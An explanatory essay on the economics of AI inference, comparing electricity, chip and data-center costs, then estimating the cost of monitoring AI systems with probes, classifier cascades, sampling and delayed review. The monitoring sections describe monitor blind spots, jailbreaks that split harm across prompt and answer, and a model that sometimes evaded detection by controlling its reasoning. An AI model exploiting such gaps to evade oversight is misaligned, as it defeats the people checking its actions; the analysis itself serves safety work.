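The 49 and 40 percent figures also aren't fully comparable, because the first is for the average chip sold and the second is for the most efficient chips available. In an older analysis, Epoch AI found that leading chips became about 30 percent more cost-effective a year. Combined with the 40 percent figure, that rate would lower electricity's share to under 4 percent after ten years.

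Epoch calculates that Nvidia's flagship chip of 2025, the GB300, has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 flagship, the P100, and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49 percent a year. Nvidia rates the P100 at 300 watts and the GB300 at up to 1,400, so the newer chip is about 43 times as energy-efficient. Because energy efficiency improved slightly more than cost-effectiveness, electricity's share of the combined cost of buying and running a chip would have fallen a little. Two chips are a small sample, but this comparison gives no sign of a steady rise in electricity's share.

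Forty-one years is also far too long to extend the central trend, at least if cumulative production drives it, as experience curves assume. Computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year because each dollar buys 1.49 times as much and spending grows by a factor of 1.68. By Epoch's figures, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. If that grew by 68 percent a year, chip purchases would exceed today's world economy in about 12 years, so spending growth has to slow well before then. On the experience curve estimated above, if cumulative production grew by only 50 percent a year, performance per dollar would improve by about 19 percent a year. Electricity's share would then shrink unless gains in energy efficiency also slowed.

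The calculation also overstates electricity's future share by assuming that all other costs fall as fast as chip prices. Most of the cost of a data center's building, cooling and substations depends on its power capacity, so those costs per token fall only as fast as energy use, and their ratio to the electricity bill stays the same. In Epoch's model, servers and network equipment cost about ten times as much per year as electricity, and buildings, land, staff and upkeep cost between three and four times as much. Even if servers and network equipment were free, electricity would make up only about 22 percent of the total. After 41 years at the central rates, its share would be about 19 percent.

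## What would have to change for the claim to come true?

For electricity to make up half the cost of running AI, everything else in a data center would have to become about 93 percent cheaper. In Epoch AI's model of a 1-gigawatt site, the chips, buildings, interest and upkeep cost about $7.9 billion a year and the power costs $0.6 billion. If "near the cost of electricity" means that power is nine tenths of the total, the other costs would have to fall by more than 99 percent. At current rates of improvement, it would take decades for electricity to reach even half the total, so the claim depends on the other costs falling faster than they do now.

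Altman expects robots to make this possible. The price of a chip covers wages, materials, energy, interest and profit, and the price of each material covers the same things, all the way back to the mine. Once people had built the first million robots "the old-fashioned way", robots would replace paid workers at every stage, including the making of more robots. If many companies owned robots, competition would remove the profits too. Interest would shrink because companies would need to borrow less. The remaining costs would be energy, ore and land with a power connection, and a chip needs little ore or land.

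The step about wages is hard to check because most of the wages are included in the price of equipment and buildings, and nobody seems to have measured them through the whole supply chain, starting with mining. Robots that only staffed the finished data center would save very little, since labor, maintenance, taxes and similar costs together make up 4 percent of Epoch's total.

Robots could also build power plants. A solar farm burns no fuel, so its owner charges mainly for panels, land, labor and interest, and automation would make those cheaper too. Electricity's share of the cost of AI would rise only if robots cut the price of chips and data centers faster than the price of power. If they cut both equally, AI could become extremely cheap while electricity stayed at 7 percent of its cost.

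### How much of a chip's price is profit?

Competition could remove much of the cost without any robots. Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900 of that, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, accounts for $1,100. The processor itself accounts for less than 15 percent. Epoch estimates that Nvidia keeps about 80 percent of the chip's price after production costs, so a B200 sells for roughly $32,000.

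Industry totals also suggest that most of what buyers pay for an AI chip is Nvidia's gross profit, which has to cover its research, software and taxes. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that Nvidia and three other designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue alone, which was $215.9 billion in the year to January 2026, according to The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned website. The comparison is crude because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and gaming chips, whose parts Epoch doesn't count.

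If chips sold for what they cost to make, Altman's claim would be close to true for the chip alone. A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's large racks, together with its share of the server and cooling, uses about $4,900 of electricity in five years at Epoch's electricity price and average load. That is three quarters of what a B200 costs to make. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu had already noted in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that the cost of power was becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing, before the producer's markup.

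The $6,400 includes other companies' profits. Three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and one, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the processors and does most of the packaging. Memory makers have sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the Korean memory maker. Epoch AI assumes that about 60 percent of processor dies work. If all of them did, the cost of making a B200 would fall by less than $400, much less than cheaper memory would save.

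Robots that could build chip plants might eventually bring in more competitors, though newcomers would also need to know how to run the plants. Recent shortages suggest that removing one bottleneck mostly exposes another. Packaging held back chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory ran short. Epoch expects the most advanced processor factories to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

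### Scenarios for a 1-gigawatt site

Epoch's model lets us estimate the effect of each change. The site holds about 600,000 chips. If Nvidia sold them for $6,400 each instead of $32,000, the owner would save about $15 billion of the $24 billion it spends on computing and network equipment. The table assumes that the site uses the same amount of power in every case.

| Change to the model | Total cost per year | Electricity's share |
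|---|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Computing equipment lasts seven years | $7.1 billion | 8% |
| Chips at manufacturing cost | $4.8 billion | 12% |
| Power price doubles | $9.1 billion | 13% |
| Free servers and network | $2.7 billion | 22% |
| Chips at manufacturing cost, seven-year life, doubled power price | $4.9 billion | 24% |
| Free servers and network, doubled power price | $3.3 billion | 36% |

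Even if servers were free, the building and its upkeep would have to become about 72 percent cheaper before electricity made up half the cost. Robots might help most here, since construction still takes a lot of manual work.

Doubling the price of power would raise electricity's share of the cost of AI by making AI more expensive, so it would satisfy the wording of Altman's claim without delivering what he promises. Prices could rise that much, though. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) argues that a century of utility regulation and public investment has kept American industrial power prices below what the power costs society. AI companies buy power at those prices and sell tokens for as much as customers will pay.

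The scenarios with cheap chips probably overstate electricity's share of the cost. If chips cost almost nothing, an owner would buy more of them and run each one more slowly, because chips use less energy per operation at lower speeds. The owner could also switch chips off when power was expensive, as Bitcoin miners do.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a computing business in which electricity is the dominant cost. Miners run specialized chips that race to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the network pays the winner in new bitcoin. Anyone can buy a machine and join. By December 2025 the network was using electricity at a rate of about 190 terawatt-hours a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. That is as much as 27 of Epoch's data centers use.

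The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms that together ran nearly half of the Bitcoin network's computing power. The median firm paid $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity and $55.50 in total cash operating costs, so electricity made up 81 percent of the total.

That figure leaves out the price of the machines. If we leave it out for Epoch's AI data center too, electricity is already about two thirds of the running costs, so the two businesses look fairly similar before hardware costs are counted.

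The survey's estimates of the cost of producing a bitcoin allow a rough correction. On 30 June 2024, a bitcoin sold for $62,763. The median miner spent $39,189 on electricity to produce one, or 62 percent of the price, and about 15 percent on other cash expenses. That left 23 percent for machines, buildings and profit. If the miner just broke even, electricity was 62 percent of the full cost of mining, compared with 7 percent for AI.

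Electricity's share of a miner's revenue also varies widely. The Cambridge report tracks a machine that was among the most efficient in 2020, assuming power at $50 per megawatt-hour. Over the next five years, its electricity cost between 9 percent and more than 90 percent of its revenue, mostly because the price of bitcoin moved. So electricity can be a small part of the price for long periods, even in a market where anyone can enter and every seller offers the same product.

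In the long run, bitcoin miners' revenue falls toward the cost of power because the network issues a fixed number of coins, however many machines take part, so each new machine reduces the others' share. Between 2020 and the end of 2024, the price of bitcoin rose 13-fold, but the daily revenue from a given amount of computing fell 60 percent as more machines joined and the reward was halved twice. A new AI chip, by contrast, produces extra tokens that somebody may want to buy.

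Miners also have no customers waiting for an answer, so they can set up wherever power is cheap. The firms surveyed paid $20 to $65 per megawatt-hour. Miners can also shut down when power is scarce, and the firms reported cutting their use by 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023. Memory is the largest item in the cost of making an AI chip, but the mining puzzle needs almost none.

The difference comes from what buyers expect to earn, not from concentration among chipmakers. Bitmain has 82 percent of the market for mining machines, and the top three companies have more than 99 percent, so that market is at least as concentrated as the one for AI chips. But Bitmain can't charge more for a machine than a miner expects to earn from it after paying for electricity, and the fixed reward limits those earnings. Nvidia can charge far more because its customers expect to earn far more.

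### Why prices stay above cost

The simplest reason that AI prices haven't fallen to cost is that computing capacity is scarce, which lets chip owners charge more than cost. Tunguz quotes two chief executives on the shortage in the second quarter of 2026. Sundar Pichai said Alphabet was still short of capacity, and Andy Jassy of Amazon expected demand to exceed capacity through 2027. Both have reason to tell investors that demand is strong, but the high rental prices of old chips in 2026 also suggest a shortage.

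Lower prices might make the shortage worse. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, an effect now known as Jevons paradox. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen more than 90 percent since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, called this an example of Jevons paradox. He may be right, but spending also rises when models can do more, and it would have risen for that reason even at constant prices.

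Economists separate the two effects by measuring the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price, ignoring the minus sign. Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run elasticities just above one, so a 10 percent price cut raises use by a little over 10 percent and leaves total spending almost unchanged. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, finds that a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use.

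The OpenRouter figure probably understates how much demand grows when a price falls. It compares different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues' estimate is more useful, and it suggests that price cuts alone won't keep chips scarce for long. But it measures only the short-run response, and the long-run response could be larger because companies need time to build products around cheaper tokens. If chips do stay scarce, the most likely cause is models that do new things, which nobody can forecast from price data.

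Developers of the best models can also charge more because their customers don't treat other models as equivalent. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can run, accounted for 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter and cost about six times as much as open-weight ones. In a 2026 version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimated that open models cost about 90 percent less than similar closed ones. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, and its users may be unusually willing to switch models, so the market as a whole may be even less sensitive to price.

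Electricity is an even smaller part of the bill for these developers' customers. Power for Epoch's site costs about $0.6 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. If Anthropic earns $50 million per megawatt, the top of Dylan Patel's estimate, electricity is a little over 1 percent of what its customers pay.

### One model, 21 prices

Competition should work best among companies selling open-weight models, because many of them can sell the same one. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, compared prices from 21 hosts of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. For a typical coding workload, with 20 input tokens for each output token and 95 percent of the input already stored from earlier steps, prices ranged from $0.59 to $1.81 per million tokens, with a median of $0.97.

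Wickham then estimated what it would cost to run the model independently. A server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips costs $550,000, or about $17,000 a month on a three-year loan at 8 percent. Renting space for it costs about $3,750 a month, bandwidth $600 and power $700. With smaller items, the total is about $23,000. At 6,000 tokens per second for each chip, and with the server busy 75 percent of the time, it would produce about 93 billion tokens a month:

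$23,000 ÷ 93,000 million tokens ≈ $0.25 per million tokens

The median host therefore charges about four times this estimate. Electricity is 3 percent of Wickham's cost and less than 1 percent of the median price.

Some of the gap may not be profit. Wickham calls the analysis crude. It left out staff costs and relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for some of the figures. The result also depends heavily on how busy the server is. At 20 percent use, a million tokens would cost about $0.92, and the median host would barely break even. A host that serves a dozen models to unpredictable customers could easily have idle servers.

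Still, competition doesn't seem to have pushed prices down to cost. Five hosts charge exactly what Moonshot AI charges, $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million of output. They seem to be copying the developer's prices instead of adding a margin to their own costs.

Buyers also struggle to tell whether a cheap host serves a model well. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on several hosts and found that prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. More expensive hosts were consistently faster but not reliably more accurate or available. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best one. One host's copy of Llama 3.3 70B did nearly as well as the others on knowledge questions but much worse on multi-step reasoning.

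A buyer who tested the hosts could save a median of 50 percent compared with the most expensive one and get the same quality. Few buyers will run those tests, and without them a cheap host can't easily prove that it is as good as an expensive one. This weakens the pressure on all hosts to lower their prices.

### Cheaper tokens without robots

In the September 2026 essay *tokens too cheap to meter*, jyn (2026) expects tokens to become as cheap as electricity "within the decade", without help from robots. The essay cites evidence that every part of inference is improving, including chips, software and model designs. The program vLLM, which many companies use to run models, became about 40 percent more energy-efficient in 15 months. Intel got 2.4 times as much output from the same hardware between two rounds of an industry test by changing only the software. Sparse models can match dense ones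 seven times their size. By jyn's reading of two charts, the cost of completing a set of benchmark tasks fell about a hundredfold between 2025 and 2026.

The essay explains well why a fixed level of ability is getting cheaper, although its opening claim that prices are falling by several orders of magnitude a year goes well beyond the 5-fold to 13-fold declines found in more careful studies. It doesn't show that the cost of tokens is approaching the cost of the electricity used to produce them, because better software and sparse models reduce both chip time and electricity use, while more efficient chips reduce only electricity use.

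One way jyn's forecast could come literally true is if people run models on computers they already own. jyn predicts that ordinary computers will run models as good as today's best within three to six years. For somebody who already owns the computer for other reasons, the only additional cost of a token is electricity. Local tokens still might not be the cheapest. At up to 15 joules per token, Adolf's figure for an Apple desktop, a million output tokens use up to about 4 kilowatt-hours, which costs 35 cents at Epoch's industrial rate, and households usually pay more. Ornn calculated that a fully busy A100 in a data center could produce a million tokens from a larger model for 12 cents of chip rent.

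### How little energy could a token use?

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that computing requires. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 12 bits, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token, and that a typical model used about 1.8 joules per token in 2024 and 2025. That is about 50 billion billion times the minimum, but the comparison has little practical meaning because the minimum covers only the bits in the finished token, not the trillion or so operations a model performs to choose it.

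Ho and colleagues estimated a more useful limit, for chips built with present technology. Such a chip loses energy mainly in switching transistors and in charging the wires that connect them:

energy per operation = (heat per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" sets a plausible range for the lowest value each part of a chip's energy use could reach, then draws random combinations from those ranges. The middle estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. The energy a multiplication takes is roughly proportional to the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule with 16-bit numbers. An H100 manages 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either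 direction.

At that limit, the same model and software would use about 9 millijoules per token instead of 1.8 joules, and the electricity for a million tokens would cost about 0.02 cents instead of 4 cents. The real limit is probably higher, since Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic units and not the longer ones to memory. Different technology could also lower it. For example, reversible circuits recover some of the energy instead of releasing it as heat.

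If efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, chips will reach the middle estimate around 2038, about 16 years after the H100's release. After that, any further fall in chip prices would raise electricity's share of the cost, up to the limit set by the price of the buildings.

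## Does cheaper inference make it cheaper to monitor AI systems?

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of monitoring any one conversation, but monitoring's share of the cost of running AI stays the same, because the conversation gets cheaper too. That share is the monitoring overhead: the cost of monitoring divided by the cost of the activity monitored. When a second model reads a chatbot's answers, it is:

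overhead = (tokens the monitor reads × its price per token read) ÷ (tokens the chatbot writes × its price per token written)

Suppose a chatbot writes a million tokens at $10 per million, and a smaller model monitors it by reading everything it writes. The monitor costs $2 per million tokens it writes but only 40 cents per million it reads, because a chip can process a whole text at once but must write one token at a time. Monitoring therefore adds 4 percent to the cost of the chatbot. If every price falls tenfold, the chatbot's tokens cost $1 and the monitor's cost 4 cents, so monitoring still adds 4 percent. If people respond by using the chatbot 20 times as much, monitoring costs 80 cents, twice what it did before prices fell.

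The overhead rises quickly if the monitor writes as well as reads. If it writes 250 tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict on a 500-token answer, those tokens add 10 percent to the cost of the answer and bring the overhead to 14 percent. OpenAI has released an open-weight monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, that reasons from a written policy in this way. But OpenAI itself uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which cases need that much computing, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, a report from the chip company Exstill.

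Agents are more expensive to monitor than chatbots because they read far more than they write, and a monitor may have to read everything they read. The table shows the monitoring overhead for the median request in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, which has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Of the input tokens, 95 percent are reused from the step before. The table assumes that reading new text costs a fifth as much per token as writing, and that reusing stored text costs a tenth as much as reading new text. The monitored activity includes the agent's own reading.

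| What the monitor reads | Monitor costs the same as the agent | Monitor costs a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history again at every step | 92% | 18% |
| Each piece of text once | 33% | 7% |
| Only what the agent writes | 2% | 0.4% |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) warns that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost, which fits the worst case in the table. The monitor in the bottom row is cheap, but a monitor that reads only what the agent writes has no record of the files and web pages the agent was responding to. A general fall in prices leaves every number in the table unchanged. Developers have lowered the overhead by changing the type of monitor and how much it reads.

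### Smaller monitors

A smaller monitor needs less arithmetic per token, but it doesn't always save as much money as its size suggests. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that looks for attempts to manipulate a model, has 22 million parameters. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, it takes 19.3 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100. At the December 2025 rental price of $1.35 an hour, running one check at a time would cost 1.4 cents per million tokens. A fully busy H100 can process a million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, more than 300 times the size, for about 1.2 cents. The classifier leaves most of its chip idle when it runs one check at a time, and an operator who needs an immediate result can't wait for enough checks to fill a batch.

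Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a chip built for a single small-model design, with the parameters and the record of each conversation stored next to the arithmetic units. They estimate that it would return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times as fast as a B300. Hardware like this could lower the overhead of monitoring because it would make small monitors cheaper but not large models. But Exstill, which wants to sell the chip, hasn't made one yet. The speeds come from circuit simulations, and the two engineers expect that better-tuned software on the B300 would roughly halve the advantage.

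### Probes

The cheapest monitors need very little computation of their own. While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. Engineers set the weights in advance by training the probe on labeled examples. As *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out, the chip already computes the activations to write the answer, so obtaining them adds no cost.

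Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate the computation needed to monitor Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic. A probe on all of the model's layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the separate 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma as a monitor would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

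A probe that scores an answer while the model is still writing it is hard to train, because the label covers the whole exchange. A harmful answer may start with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a refusal.

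Researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. About 1.4 percent of the attacks got past the probe. It beat a small separate classifier and nearly matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless science questions more often.

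Google DeepMind's probes look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that the best ones were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with a written detection prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. When a probe averages its scores over a long document, thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a harmful passage, so one of the new designs uses the highest score instead. Training on long documents gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. The new probes did little to stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until something works.

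Only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe, and each model needs its own. A company that builds its product on another developer's model through an online service gets back only text, so it must pay for a separate monitor to read that text. Probes, the cheapest kind of monitoring, are therefore available to developers and anyone who runs an open-weight model, but not to most businesses that use AI.

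### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cheap monitor doesn't have to make the final decision. It can pass suspicious cases to a better one, in an arrangement that engineers call a cascade:

overhead = cost of the first check + (share of cases passed on × cost of the second check)

Each cost here is a fraction of the cost of the monitored activity. The first check can raise many false alarms because the second will clear most of them before any user notices.

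Anthropic's first classifier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier on the user's prompt and another on the model's answer. The researchers estimated that this added 23.7 percent to the cost of inference, based on the number of tokens each classifier would read and write in 1,000 exchanges sampled from Anthropic's chatbot. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the system cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary users' requests, or about 1 in 260.

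Red-teamers, whom a developer invites to attack its system, later found jailbreaks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the two together, which cost 50 percent more than the old pair. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which cost about a third as much and passed about 10 percent of traffic on to the main one. By the formula, this setup costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 times as much as running the main classifier on everything. Over the same period, they cut the cost of the main classifier by about two thirds with a newer model and better software.

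Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, which cost almost nothing and passed about 5.5 percent of traffic on to the main classifier. This cut the total cost to about 0.055 times the cost of running the main classifier on everything, an eighth of the previous figure. The table compares the four versions.

| System | Compute, relative to the first | Ordinary requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
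|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. In the final system, the second check combines the scores of the probe and the classifier, which catch more together than either does alone because they make different mistakes.

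If the first system in the table added the same 23.7 percent to computing as the one Anthropic measured in 2025, the last one adds about 0.8 percent. Anthropic's estimate, which Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite, is roughly 1 percent of the computing for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The classifier needs the same amount of computing whichever model it guards, so the percentage depends on the model. On a model that needed a fifth as much computing, the same system would add about 5 percent.

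The evidence that the final system is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is also the safest. A system no better than the original two-classifier version would be expected to produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but would produce one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. The red-teamers' questions and rewards also changed between versions. Skilled attackers outside the reward program found attacks on the two-classifier version that worked on every question, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. No red-teamer found such an attack on the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours.

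Google's cascade uses two thresholds instead of one. The system accepts the probe's score when it is very low or very high, and sends cases with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. They also report that a cascade can outperform either monitor alone by sending about 8 percent of cases to Flash. If all cases were the same length, that would cut the cost only to about a twelfth, so the fiftieth presumably comes from different thresholds or from sending Flash mostly short prompts.

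### Reading less, or reading later

A developer can also monitor only a sample. If the monitor in the first example reads 5 percent of conversations, chosen at random, its overhead falls from 4 percent to 0.2 percent. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad conversation is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share read)ⁿ

where n is the number of bad conversations. If a model misbehaves in 50 conversations, a 5 percent sample will include at least one of them 92 percent of the time. If it misbehaves once, the chance is 5 percent. Sampling is a good way to find out whether a model has a bad habit, but a poor way to catch a single theft of data.

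Reviewing everything later also saves money, because a monitor that runs on idle chips adds little more than the cost of its electricity. With electricity at 7 percent of the total cost, a monitor with a 4 percent overhead would add only about 0.3 percent if it always ran on idle chips. The savings are smaller during a chip shortage, because the owner could rent out the idle chips instead. A delayed monitor can also read an agent's session once, at the end, instead of rereading the history at every step. In the table of agent costs, that change alone cuts the overhead from 18 percent to 7 percent.

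However, a late check can't block a harmful output, and even a short delay involves a choice between safety and speed. NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's software for screening chatbots, checks an answer in blocks of 200 tokens by default. Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but the user either waits longer for the first words or sees more text before the monitor has approved it.

OpenAI chose delayed review when it began monitoring the coding agents its staff use. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, reviewed the agents' actions and reasoning within 30 minutes of a session ending. In five months, it reviewed tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system, and none triggered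 the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to review.

The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. This is reassuring but not a strong test, since employees probably notice the most obvious misbehavior. It doesn't show how much misbehavior both the employees and the monitor missed.

### How much of the activity do monitors cover?

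The share of bad behavior a monitoring system catches is the share of activity it covers multiplied by its detection rate within that activity. A monitor that covers half of a company's agents and detects 99 percent of their bad behavior catches less than half of the total. An overhead figure is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage.

OpenAI has published both. In the summer of 2026, its models were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored the runs it considered riskiest, especially its staff's use of its best models and the largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It had monitored some, but not all, of the training and inference in which models used tools such as a web browser or a command line.

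That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader system that covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's best models. For the more capable Astra, it covers all inference with tools. Probes or similar classifiers check every token and pass possible problems to a series of increasingly expensive automated investigators, which read the model's actions, its reasoning where available and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

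OpenAI estimates that this uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads. That is about 20 times Anthropic's 1 percent, but the two companies are monitoring for different things. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content in conversations. OpenAI's investigators have to work out whether a long series of actions, each of which may look normal, amounts to an attempt to steal data or disable a safeguard. A developer may need both kinds of monitoring, so the two percentages could add up.

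In September 2026, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers, so that it covers all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this comes with "significant compute cost" but doesn't give a percentage. The monitoring doesn't cover conversations in which Astra uses no tools, though OpenAI has other classifiers for misuse.

Outsiders have little way to check developers' claims about their monitoring. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (November 2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test each claim. These include claims that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses its own models, and that they would notice if an agent started running somewhere without permission. They write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, which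 often build the monitors from their own internal models. An evaluator would therefore also have to test whether the monitors are trustworthy.

### Can a cheap monitor keep up with a better model?

If a monitor of fixed ability were always good enough, its overhead would fall quickly, because its price would drop by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year while the best models didn't get cheaper to run. The 4 percent overhead in the first example would fall below 1 percent after a year. The overhead stays constant only if developers keep replacing the monitor with a better one as their models improve.

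Whether a monitor has to improve along with the model it watches depends on the task. An old, cheap model can still recognize instructions for making a nerve agent, because those instructions don't get harder to recognize when the model writing them improves. The good results for probes and small classifiers mostly come from tasks like this. To judge whether a change to a large program contains a deliberate flaw, though, a monitor has to understand the program nearly as well as the agent that wrote the change. Nobody has shown that a probe or a small classifier can do that reliably.

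A weak monitor can make up part of the difference by reasoning longer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a weak monitor caught more of a strong agent's misbehavior when it used more computing on each case. The gain per unit of computing was larger when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. This helps explain why OpenAI's investigators are so expensive, since every extra token of reasoning a monitor writes adds to its side of the overhead formula, at the price of output tokens rather than input tokens.

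The developer can also spend more on the agent itself to make it easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing for the same work. That cost wouldn't appear in the monitoring overhead as usually calculated, and would even make the overhead look smaller, because it counts as part of the activity being monitored.

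Recent models have made monitoring harder. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If developers respond with stronger monitors and longer investigations, the cost of monitoring could rise even as the price per token falls.

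### Who pays for monitoring?

The developer pays for monitoring, but much of the benefit goes to other people. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, that company and its users bear much of the damage. Suppose monitoring costs $1 million a year and prevents an average of $5 million in harm, of which the developer would have borne $500,000 through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Society gains a net $4 million, but the developer loses $500,000, so a developer that considers only its own profits won't monitor.

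Developers do benefit from monitoring. OpenAI says that monitoring shows how its models behave, which helps it improve them, and a developer's own systems are often the first that a misbehaving agent can damage. A spokesperson said that the 20 percent compute cost reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In that setting, OpenAI is protecting itself as well as others, so it has more reason to pay for monitoring than a company that only sells access to a model.

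How much the overhead costs a developer depends on competition and the supply of chips. Suppose a developer earns $50 million of revenue per megawatt and spends $10 million to $15 million on computing, which are Dylan Patel's figures for Anthropic. If it could buy as many chips as it wanted, a 20 percent overhead would cost it $2 million to $3 million per megawatt of computing it sells, or 4 to 6 percent of revenue. If it couldn't get more chips, monitoring would use a sixth of its existing supply, and it would lose about 17 percent of its revenue. With a 1 percent overhead, it would lose about 1 percent of revenue even during a shortage.

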